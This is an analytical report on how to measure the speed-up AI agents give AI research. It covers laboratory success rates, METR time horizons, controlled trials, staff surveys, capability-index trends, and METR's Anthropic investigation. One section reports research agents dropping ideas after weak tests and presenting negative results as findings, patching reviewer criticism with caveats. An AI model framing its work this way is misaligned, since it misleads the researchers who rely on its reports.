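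Researchers can also have good reasons to delegate tasks that will probably fail. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and it takes 20 minutes to write the request and check the result. If the researcher can recognise a failure in those 20 minutes, delegating saves time on average whenever the agent has more than a one-in-nine chance of success:

break-even success rate = time to ask and check ÷ time to do the task = 20 ÷ 180 ≈ 11%

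By this standard, even March's 13% success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks could have made delegation worthwhile. If checking becomes easier, the break-even rate falls further and researchers will try agents on less promising tasks. Say a researcher first delegates ten tasks with a 50% chance of success, then adds ten with a 15% chance. The agents become more useful to the researcher because the expected number of successes rises from 5 to 6.5, but they look less capable because the success rate drops from 50% to about 33%.

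When failures are hard to spot, even a 90% success rate might not be good enough, because a flawed analysis that looks convincing could set the team back a week. Researchers may keep such tasks for themselves, in which case the success rates don't measure how agents would do on them.

Changes in working habits can have similar effects. A researcher who has learned that agents lose track during six-hour tasks might split the hardest ones into two-hour pieces. The tasks left in the four-to-eight-hour band would be ones agents can handle whole, so the success rate there would rise. Researchers also run more agents at once than they did at the start of the year. If three agents work on the same bug in separate sessions and one fixes it, the researcher has the fix, but a count of sessions would show two failures and one success.

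Some tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or to make an unworkable idea work. The best answer is then a well-supported "no", which is useful in research, but a classifier that compares the outcome with the request could easily mark it as a failure.

### Time horizons on fixed tasks

Benchmarks avoid these problems by giving every model the same tasks. The best-known example for coding agents is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They tested 12 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 170 research and software tasks, ranging from steps that take seconds to projects that take many hours. They based each task's length on the time needed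 by skilled people who knew the field but were new to that particular task.

A model passes a task if it reaches the required score within its budget, and otherwise fails. METR then fits a curve that relates success to task length:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β · log₂(h / t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and log on the left is the natural logarithm. The 50% horizon is h, since p is one half when t equals h. The steepness β measures how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is shorter than h by a factor of 2^(1.39/β), which is 4 if β is 0.7 and about 8 if β is 0.46. Two models can therefore have the same 50% horizon and very different 80% horizons.

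A 50% horizon of twelve hours means that the agent succeeds at about half of the benchmark tasks that take a person twelve hours. The agent itself might take 30 minutes. The figure doesn't mean that the agent can work alone for twelve hours, or replace a person for that long.

The estimates become very uncertain when a model can solve most of the tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to about 8 or 20 hours. The longest tasks in the suite took people about 30 hours, and longer ones are expensive to add. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can leave their jobs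 for that long. OpenAI's method doesn't have this problem, because its researchers supply new tasks every day, but it has to estimate the human times instead of measuring them.

Lee also argues that benchmark tasks are unlike much real work because they are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. In a workplace, goals can change during a project, and people may disagree about whether it went well. Epoch AI gives the example of coordinating five projects at once in a million lines of code, with no clear criterion for success. Training a small language model on new data, which is closer to a typical benchmark task, is much simpler.

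### Minutes at OpenAI, hours on the benchmark

Ramez Naam used the laboratories' own data to argue that time horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, published in November 2026, Naam estimated that agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and about nine minutes long at Google. The Google estimate comes from a chart that Google DeepMind published with its model Gemini 4 Argon. The chart is very similar to OpenAI's but covers only one period, so it can't show a trend.

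The benchmark-based estimates are far higher. Among the models METR has tested, a rise of about five points on Epoch's capability index corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon. Naam extends this relationship to newer models and gets horizons of about nine hours, 33 times as long as the one he found at OpenAI, and about six hours, 41 times as long as the one at Google. The gap is over 100-fold for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI soon automates its own development.

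Naam's OpenAI figure already includes adjustments in the agents' favor for requests that were ambiguous or impossible, and for errors in the tools that agents use. He reports that the uncertainty in these adjustments doesn't change his conclusions much.

A gap this large probably isn't due to noise, but the two sides of the comparison measure different things. The most important difference is whose time they count. METR times skilled people who are new to the task. Naam acknowledges that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times as fast, but replies that the gaps are much larger than tenfold. They are, but a tenfold correction would still account for most of each gap, reducing 33-fold to about 3-fold and 41-fold to about 4-fold. The remaining gap would be no more than about two doublings.

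The correction applies only if the laboratories' classifiers estimate how long their own researchers would take. In that case, a task that OpenAI's classifier puts at 16 minutes could correspond to well over two hours on METR's scale. If the classifier instead estimates how long a capable outsider would take, no correction is needed and the gap is close to what Naam reports. OpenAI could settle this by timing its researchers and capable outsiders on a sample of real tasks.

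The benchmark side of the comparison is also partly an extrapolation. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is about 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI, rather than 33 times. The comparison is indirect because Anthropic makes that model, but it suggests that extending the trend to models METR hasn't tested accounts for about one doubling of the gap. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated further, using Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks 30 to 40 hours long.

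What counts as success also differs. On METR's benchmark, an agent gets a fixed budget and nobody interrupts it. A researcher at OpenAI may step in after five minutes because the agent is slow, and the November figures wouldn't count this as a success without intervention, even if the agent would have finished correctly. Real tasks also have no fixed budget. One researcher may give up on an agent after spending a few dollars, while another lets it run all night.

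I expect some gap to remain even after all these corrections. Naam points out that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to be able to score them. He acknowledges that METR and *AI 2027* already expected real work to be harder than the benchmark, so the dispute is mainly about how large the gap is and whether it is growing.

### Fast growth at 50%, slow growth at 80%

More importantly, Naam claims that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either the benchmark trend or *AI 2027* would predict. If the gap between real work and benchmarks were constant, forecasts based on benchmarks would only be too early, and real work would reach the predicted level a few doublings later. A widening gap would mean that the forecasts also overestimate how fast the horizon grows.

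The two bands that OpenAI published in November allow a rough check. The table below assumes that every task in a band has the length at the band's midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 or 5.7 hours), and is based on a curve of the type METR uses, drawn through the two success rates. The last row also assumes that 10% of the tasks at every length were impossible.

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
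| March | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| October, adjusted for impossible tasks | 3.0 hours | 26 minutes |

By this calculation, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is at least as fast as on METR's benchmark, where Lee gives a doubling time of six or seven months. But the 80% horizon grew by only about 30%, so Naam could be right that it is growing slowly, even though agents are improving quickly at tasks where they used to fail most of the time.

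The 80% figures are fragile because they come from extending the curve far below the shortest band. A slightly lower October rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks, 32% instead of 35%, would have lengthened the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 28 while hardly changing the 50% horizon. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is also partly luck, since his figure includes adjustments that the second row leaves out.

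The 80% horizon may lag because some failures have little to do with an agent's ability, such as those caused by a vague request, a broken tool or missing permissions. These failures affect short tasks as well as long ones, and a better model may not prevent them. If 15% of tasks failed for these reasons, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, so even a large improvement in the model would move the 80% horizon slowly.

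Which horizon matters more depends on how the researcher uses the agent. At a success rate of 50%, someone has to check everything, which is fine when checking is quick. Reliability matters much more for work that runs overnight without supervision. METR notes that raising the success rate from 95% to 100% can be far more valuable than raising it from 40% to 45%. If an agent has an 80% chance of completing each of ten steps and nobody corrects its mistakes, it completes all ten about 11% of the time.

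The period Naam examined was also unusual because it included the security restrictions OpenAI introduced from 20 July. Agents may have failed at some tasks because they had lost access to files or tools. Naam's adjustment for tool errors might account for some of these failures, but not for tasks that researchers stopped delegating because of the restrictions. OpenAI could find out how much the restrictions mattered by comparing the reasons for failure before and after 20 July.

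METR is working on benchmarks that are closer to real work, and released a new report on the day Naam published his essay. Messier benchmark tasks would remove one difference between benchmark results and the laboratories' own success rates. But the laboratories' rates would still depend on which tasks researchers choose to give agents. To remove that effect, a laboratory would need to run each new model on the same sample of past tasks, including ones that researchers had kept for themselves.

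## Surveys and controlled trials

A success rate can't measure the uplift from agents, because it doesn't show how the same work would have gone without them. Two direct ways to estimate uplift are to ask the people who do the work, or to have them do some of it with AI and some without and compare the results. A randomised controlled trial randomly assigns which work is done with AI, so the two sets of work shouldn't differ systematically in any other way.

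### Slower with AI, and convinced of the opposite

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known trial of this kind, which METR ran between February and June 2025. METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they already contributed to. On average, they had five years' experience with their projects, which averaged over a million lines of code.

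Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including any changes a reviewer asked for. Because they defined the tasks before the coin flip, writing longer code or splitting work into smaller pull requests couldn't make AI look more productive than it was.

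Becker and colleagues measured the percentage change in time:

change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

Over 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. A simple ratio of the average times gives 34%, but the tasks randomly assigned to allow AI were somewhat harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. The 19% estimate corrects for this.

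The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%. The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they could not tell whether AI was helping.

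In the screen recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting and reviewing the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, where they presumably needed less help. When they could use AI, developers wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour a task was forecast to take, so a company that measured productivity by lines of code would have recorded a gain.

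The 19% figure comes from models that are now several generations old, and Becker and colleagues warned at the time that AI might well speed up people working on smaller or less familiar projects. The developers' mistaken beliefs are more relevant today, because laboratories still ask their staff how much AI speeds them up.

### The follow-up trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025, when many developers had begun using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the estimates and gives reasons not to trust them. The data cover more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial (METR, 2026).

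| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning developers appeared to work about 1.2 times as fast with AI, and the new ones hardly faster. Both intervals include zero change, so neither result rules out a small slowdown. The change among the returning developers suggests that the tools had improved, but only ten of the original 16 came back, and they may have been the ones who least minded working without AI.

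METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It bases this largely on conversations with the participants, and calls its own data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

### How a trial loses the largest gains

The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made more of them decline.

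Of the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it, the kind of task where AI saves the most time.

Suppose ten developers each have ten tasks that take two hours each by hand. For eight of the developers, AI cuts seven of the tasks to 1.9 hours and the other three to half an hour. The remaining two are skilled users of agents and finish every task in one hour. The table shows what a trial would find if the two skilled users refused to join and some of the others kept the three tasks that AI speeds up most out of the trial.

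| What enters the trial | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers and all tasks | 200 | 138.4 | 31% |
| Two skilled users refuse | 160 | 118.4 | 26% |
| Four of the other eight also hold back tasks | 136 | 112.4 | 17% |
| All eight hold back tasks | 112 | 106.4 | 5% |

This bias makes the trial underestimate how much time AI saves. AI saves these developers almost a third of their time, but the trial could measure a saving of as little as 5%. Random assignment can't correct this, because it only balances the tasks that people submit.

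Some developers also failed to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one completed none of theirs. If people abandon the tasks that are slowest by hand, the average time without AI falls and the trial again understates the gain.

METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speed-up. It notes that selection seemed to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But the developers who use AI most are the most likely to refuse, and they probably resemble researchers at an AI laboratory more closely than the other volunteers do.

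Measured time savings could also overstate the value of the work agents contribute. Some participants told METR that they had started choosing tasks that suit agents. Saving a lot of time on such a task is worth little if the developer would otherwise have skipped it.

### Several agents at once

A trial like METR's also has to measure how long each task took, which is hard when a developer works on something else while an agent runs. Suppose a developer has three tasks that would each take an hour by hand. The developer starts three agents at the same time, and each finishes in an hour and takes up 15 minutes of the developer's attention.

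The developer did three hours' work in one hour, a threefold speed-up. Timing each task separately would not show this, because the gain comes from doing the tasks together. Recording the time from start to finish gives an hour per task and no saving from AI, while recording only the developer's attention gives 15 minutes per task and a fourfold speed-up.

The comparison becomes less reliable if the developer does one task by hand while an agent works on another in the background, because the same hour could count towards the task with AI, the task without it, or both. METR judged this problem less serious than selection in its own trial. It would be much more serious at OpenAI, where most researchers were running at least four agents at once by October.

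Each alternative METR considered has a drawback. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI stops them from holding back tasks, but it requires more participants to detect an effect and probably makes more developers refuse to join. Shorter trials with higher pay could persuade people to work without AI for a while. But as agents improve, working by hand becomes slower by comparison, and trials get more expensive.

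### Comparing two models

METR tried another design in November 2026, in which everyone does the same task with AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active human time to speed up a fine-tuning script, which gives an existing model further training. METR randomly assigned them to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

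This design avoids most of the earlier problems. Participants couldn't hold back tasks and had no reason to refuse. Counting only active human time leaves out the hours an agent works alone, and comparing the time needed for equal performance prevents either group from gaining by doing worse work.

But the 1.8 is the speed-up from a newer model over an older one, not over working without AI. If Opus 4.6 had made people 1.5 times as fast as they were by hand, Fable 5 would have made them about 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 had given no speed-up, Fable 5 would have made them 1.8 times as fast. The trial had no group working without AI, so its results can't distinguish between these cases.

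Models have also improved very quickly at making training code run faster. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Claude Opus 4 made the code in an internal Anthropic test about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast a year later. An experienced researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The gain from a new model may be smaller on research that has no single number to improve. METR describes the trial as a pilot of the method, and a laboratory could repeat it with other tasks whenever it has a new model.

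Economists have avoided the need for volunteers by comparing whole firms. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records of 300 million work events, including code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both AI assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but the firms' software output didn't rise to match. With agents, the obstacle was code review, which took longer and led to more comments and revisions. Developers who dislike working without AI can't drop out of a study like this. But firms choose when to adopt AI, and they may do so when other things are changing too, so the comparison is less reliable than one based on random assignment.

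### What staff say about their own speed

Surveys give much higher figures than the trials. In March 2026, 130 Anthropic employees estimated how much Mythos Preview increased their output, and the median answer was fourfold. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers this somewhat too high, partly because of METR's research on developers overestimating their gains. By October, according to Infobae, staff estimated in informal Slack polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. In its investigation of the company, METR dismissed these polls as very weak evidence.

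Some of the gap between surveys and trials may come from developers misjudging how much time AI saves them. Developers in the 2025 trial believed that AI had cut their time to 80% of what it would have been, when it had actually risen to 119%. They were wrong by a factor of about 1.5. An error of that size would reduce Anthropic's fourfold gain to about 2.7-fold, which is still large. But the error could easily be bigger now. Developers in the trial did nearly half of their tasks without AI, so they could compare the two, while one Anthropic employee said in 2026 that they hadn't written any code themselves for about five months.

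The wording of the question matters at least as much. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, including software engineers, researchers, academics and managers. The median respondent said their tasks would have taken three times as long without AI. METR also asked three questions about the value of their work, such as how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them. The median answers to these questions were between 1.4 and 2.

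Both kinds of answer can be correct. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and spends 20 of them on work that AI can't help with. In the other 20, the researcher uses agents to do what would have taken 100 hours by hand. The week's work would have taken 120 hours without AI, so the speed-up is threefold. But without AI the researcher would have done only the most valuable 20 of those 100 hours' work. If each of the other 80 is worth a fifth as much as an ordinary hour, the week's value rises from 40 ordinary hours to 56, or 1.4-fold.

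Even the answers about value may be too high. Seven respondents reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Its own staff gave lower estimates than any other group. METR suspects that knowing about the earlier trial made their answers more accurate, though they may also have overcorrected or done different work.

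Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, the second month of the trial in which METR measured a slowdown. The two results don't contradict each other, because the respondents were mostly different people from the trial's participants and did different work. But the survey estimate relies on memory, which is less reliable than a measurement taken at the time.

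Estimates based on records of people's work don't rely on their memories, but they still depend on which tasks people chose to do with AI. METR (2026) used Claude Code transcripts from January to estimate that AI made seven of its technical staff 1.5 to 13 times as fast on the tasks they used it for. METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit on the productivity gain. It thinks the actual gain was much lower, because people don't create ten times as much value just by doing some tasks ten times as fast.

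### What researchers would give up for their agents

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount.

These answers imply a rough figure for uplift. If a team with agents and 60% of its people would do as well as the full team without agents, and output is proportional to headcount, the agents multiply each person's output by

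1 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.7

On the same assumption, the answer about computing power gives 1 / (1 − 0.3), or about 1.4. If a team's output grows less than proportionally with its size, as it often does, losing 40% of the people reduces output by less than 40%, and the implied uplift is below 1.7. OpenAI's researchers therefore seem to value their agents highly, but far less than a fourfold or 12-fold speed-up would suggest.

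The trade is also an imperfect measure of the agents' value. A team that has organised its work around agents would lose more by going without them for three months than a team that never had them, which makes the agents look more valuable. Researchers' reluctance to give up colleagues may have had the opposite effect. The trade was also hypothetical. In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, but METR considers this weak evidence too, since most of the value of an employee's work goes to the employer. It has suggested making such questions real by taking away some respondents' AI for a month.

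### A survey on replacing researchers

Anthropic has also used a staff survey to judge risk. In its February 2026 risk report, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its evidence that the model couldn't automate AI research came mainly from a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

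METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* identifies several faults in this survey. The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%", so someone who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. Answers this coarse can't show that a risk is very low. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

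Five of the 16 employees initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that the five had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but people may feel more need to give a reassuring answer in conversation than on a form. Checking only the high answers also corrects mistakes in one direction, because Anthropic would not have contacted an employee who misread the question and chose the lowest option.

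Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) objected in its original review that one of the five had never directly answered the question and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR dropped this objection from an updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

The wording may also have influenced respondents. Anthropic told employees that the survey was one of its main inputs for deciding whether to rule out a higher risk level, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered this and the small number of respondents minor problems. It was more concerned that employees might be poor judges of what AI does for their work, citing its 2025 trial.

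The survey is also weak evidence about uplift, because AI could speed up research greatly without replacing anyone. METR gives the example of AI that does all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people choose the direction. An employee could truthfully answer that such a system can't replace a researcher, even if it had made the laboratory several times as fast.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field of research.

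### Why surveys are still useful

Despite these faults, surveys cost little, and a company can run one in days, while a trial takes months and may be out of date when it ends. Surveys can also cover work that is hard to time, such as choosing a research direction, and they don't require anyone to stop using AI. Chan and colleagues count staff surveys among the easiest ways for companies to compare how much AI speeds up safety research versus other research, and expect trials comparing people with AI to take much more effort.

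A laboratory can also repeat a survey. If staff always overestimate by about the same factor, the trend can be informative even when the level is wrong. METR's respondents predicted that by March 2027 AI would make their work 2.5 times as valuable as it would be without AI, compared with twice as valuable in 2026. Asking them again in 2027 would show whether they still believe those numbers, but not whether the numbers were right. Staff could also overestimate by more if enthusiasm for AI grows.

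METR recommends that laboratories ask about value instead of speed, survey more people, and include managers or staff who study productivity. A manager who has to decide whether agents are worth their cost sees the results of many people's work. Managers may also misjudge productivity, but they are less likely to mistake enjoyable work for productive work.

### Whether the work is good enough

A speed-up is worth little if the work gets worse. The test in the previous section provides a small check on quality, since researchers rejected the papers that agents wrote on the researchers' own unpublished questions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calls this method a shadow evaluation. The researchers had spent months on the same questions, so they could judge the papers in more depth than a conference reviewer with a few hours.

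The two papers scored 2 and 1 on a 1-to-6 scale like the one conference reviewers use. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, had started with ideas similar to the researchers', but dropped them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agents then presented their negative results as findings. A run using another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on one of the questions failed in much the same ways.

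The engineering went far better. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty machines and wrote code to reproduce every result. They overcame every technical obstacle except one bug in the software that ran them, which Kirgis and colleagues fixed. Of 11 collaborators who had made predictions about the engineering, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. In METR's 2025 trial, experts had made the opposite mistake and overestimated AI.

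The agents also had other AI systems review their drafts. These reviews found many of the faults that the researchers later criticised, but listed them alongside minor ones, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds. This might mean AI is better at recognising poor research than at doing good research, but the test included no good paper, so the reviewer may reject any paper it is given.

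The agents worked almost entirely alone, so the test doesn't measure uplift. A researcher working with the same agent could have rejected the artificial datasets on the first day and kept the engineering, which might have saved weeks. Agents do better at improving well-defined measures, so how much they would speed up a laboratory depends on how much of its progress comes from that kind of work and how much from open-ended questions like these. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know the split.

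## Measuring the pace of progress and tracing it to agents

Another way to estimate what agents contribute is to check whether a laboratory's models are improving faster than they used to. If they are, agents are an obvious possible cause. This approach doesn't depend on what staff believe about their own speed, or on volunteers who are willing to work by hand. It does require measuring how fast the models are improving and separating the agents' contribution from everything else that changed at the company in the same months.

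### From benchmark scores to a rate

A single benchmark can track progress only for a while. Early models fail nearly every question and later ones answer nearly all of them, so the scores separate models only in between. A capability index gets around this by including benchmarks of different difficulty. Epoch AI's index, the ECI, assumes that each model has a capability C, that each benchmark has a difficulty D, and that

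expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a measures how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A program then searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. The result allows comparisons between models that never took the same test, provided that other models connect them. Anthropic's version, the AECI, also uses the company's internal benchmarks, so its scores don't match the public ones.

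On a benchmark with D at 150 and a at 0.2, a model with a capability of 140 should score 12%, one at 150 should score 50%, one at 160 should score 88%, and one at 170 should score 98%. Near 50%, an extra percentage point corresponds to 0.2 points of capability. Between 97% and 98%, it corresponds to 2.1 points, or about seven weeks of progress at Anthropic's pace before late 2025. Once most of the benchmarks in an index are this easy for a strong model, a few faulty questions can shift its capability estimate by the equivalent of weeks of progress.

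Analysts measure the pace of progress by plotting each record score against its date and fitting a line that bends at a chosen date. The speed-up is the slope after the bend divided by the slope before it. The scores have no natural unit, so gaining twice as many points a year means twice the pace only if a point represents as much progress at 160 as at 130.

### What moves the ratio

The measured speedup can depend heavily on where the bend in the trend is placed. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, gives two of Anthropic's estimates. Growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (1.86 times) if the bend is at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 points (4.28 times) if it is one model later, at Claude Opus 4.6. The second estimate depends on the jump to a single model, Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.7 came out after Mythos Preview and scored close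 to the old trend, but the calculation excludes it because it didn't set a record.

Todd made a similar point about Mythos Preview in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*. It was one data point, and it might have reflected an unusually large increase in training compute that the company couldn't sustain.

The baseline period matters too, because progress before the bend wasn't steady. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, improved two to three times as fast as other models on three metrics. It found no acceleration on a fourth metric, built from a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

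A baseline that spans the change to reasoning models averages the slower progress before it with the faster progress after it. Suppose a company gained 10 points a year for 11 months, then 20 points a year for eight months, and now gains 28 points a year. Its current pace is about twice its average over the first 19 months, which was about 14 points a year, but only 1.4 times its pace over the last eight of those months.

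Including unreleased models can also change whether progress appears to have sped up. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his newsletter, thezvi, that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that Mythos was a one-off jump with no lasting change of pace. The company's recent internal models make that argument hard to maintain. Leaving them out would bias the measurement, because the most capable agents helped build the newest models.

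Including unreleased models also risks mixing release dates with training dates. Companies finish training models months before releasing them, so every model in the series needs the same kind of date. For example, models might gain 15 points a year and come out four months after training ends. If an analyst dates old models by release and new ones by the end of training, the last 15 points will seem to have taken eight months instead of twelve, making progress look 1.5 times as fast as it was.

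### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's investigation is the most thorough attempt so far to measure and explain a laboratory's acceleration. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked with data no outsider had seen before. The data covered pretraining (the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text), reinforcement learning, training compute in each area, headcount, code, spending on agents and benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR also held about 15 interviews with the laboratory's key staff, which excluded particularly sensitive topics.

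Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

METR estimates that AECI scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval doesn't cover every source of uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analyses, and it fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR says the lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

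METR's overall judgement is a separate figure that also draws on non-public evidence. Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Some disagreement remained within the team, which had started from the view that a clear acceleration would be surprising. Returns to research usually diminish, and progress depends heavily on growth in computing power, so doubling the pace would require remarkable growth in other inputs.

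The judgement applies only to well-specified tasks, where a program or a grader can check whether the model succeeded. METR is less sure how far the acceleration extends to broader, vaguer work. The index may exaggerate real improvement because it focuses on tasks that are easy to verify, although it has sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects. Anthropic's pace from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

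In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from METR's tests of public models that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic's own benchmarks are also increasingly saturated. Saturation adds noise to the recent scores that determine the slope after October 2025.

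### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic had published lower figures shortly before. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a technical document released with the model in September, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times. According to Infobae, METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than the Haiku figure because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. These three figures don't establish that the pace is still rising, because the first is a lower bound and the other two both fall well inside METR's confidence interval.

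In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that exceeding a factor of two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

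Anthropic has a safety threshold for AI that doubles the company's pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An index with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 can't show whether a company is just below or just above two. A threshold that depends on such an estimate needs a rule for what to do when the interval includes the threshold.

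### Attribution by elimination

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this figure substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled, it would have risen to only 1.2 times the old rate without AI's share of the increase, so AI is making progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 / 1.2). This estimate covers only the change since the baseline period. Anthropic's staff already used AI in 2024 and 2025, and any help they got from it then is part of the old rate.

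Part of the support for the 80% is direct. METR found interviews and surveys consistent with a doubling due to AI, and it saw internal documents on research that AI had done autonomously. The rest is an argument by elimination, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025.
2. Faster growth in training compute didn't cause this.
3. No other input apart from AI changed enough to cause it.
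4. Anthropic's use of AI grew at the right time and by a large enough amount.

If all of these hold, AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

The interval makes it very likely that Anthropic's progress on the index accelerated somewhat, but part of the acceleration may be Anthropic catching up with its competitors. Naam thinks that catching up explains much of the acceleration in the public record. A company that starts behind can adopt methods that others have already found, and so improve faster than the leaders without doing research any faster. The drop to 1.4 when all developers are included fits his reading, but it also fits METR's idea that other companies tune their models more to benchmarks. Catching up can't explain the acceleration if Anthropic's models keep improving at the new pace well after they have drawn level with the best of the others.

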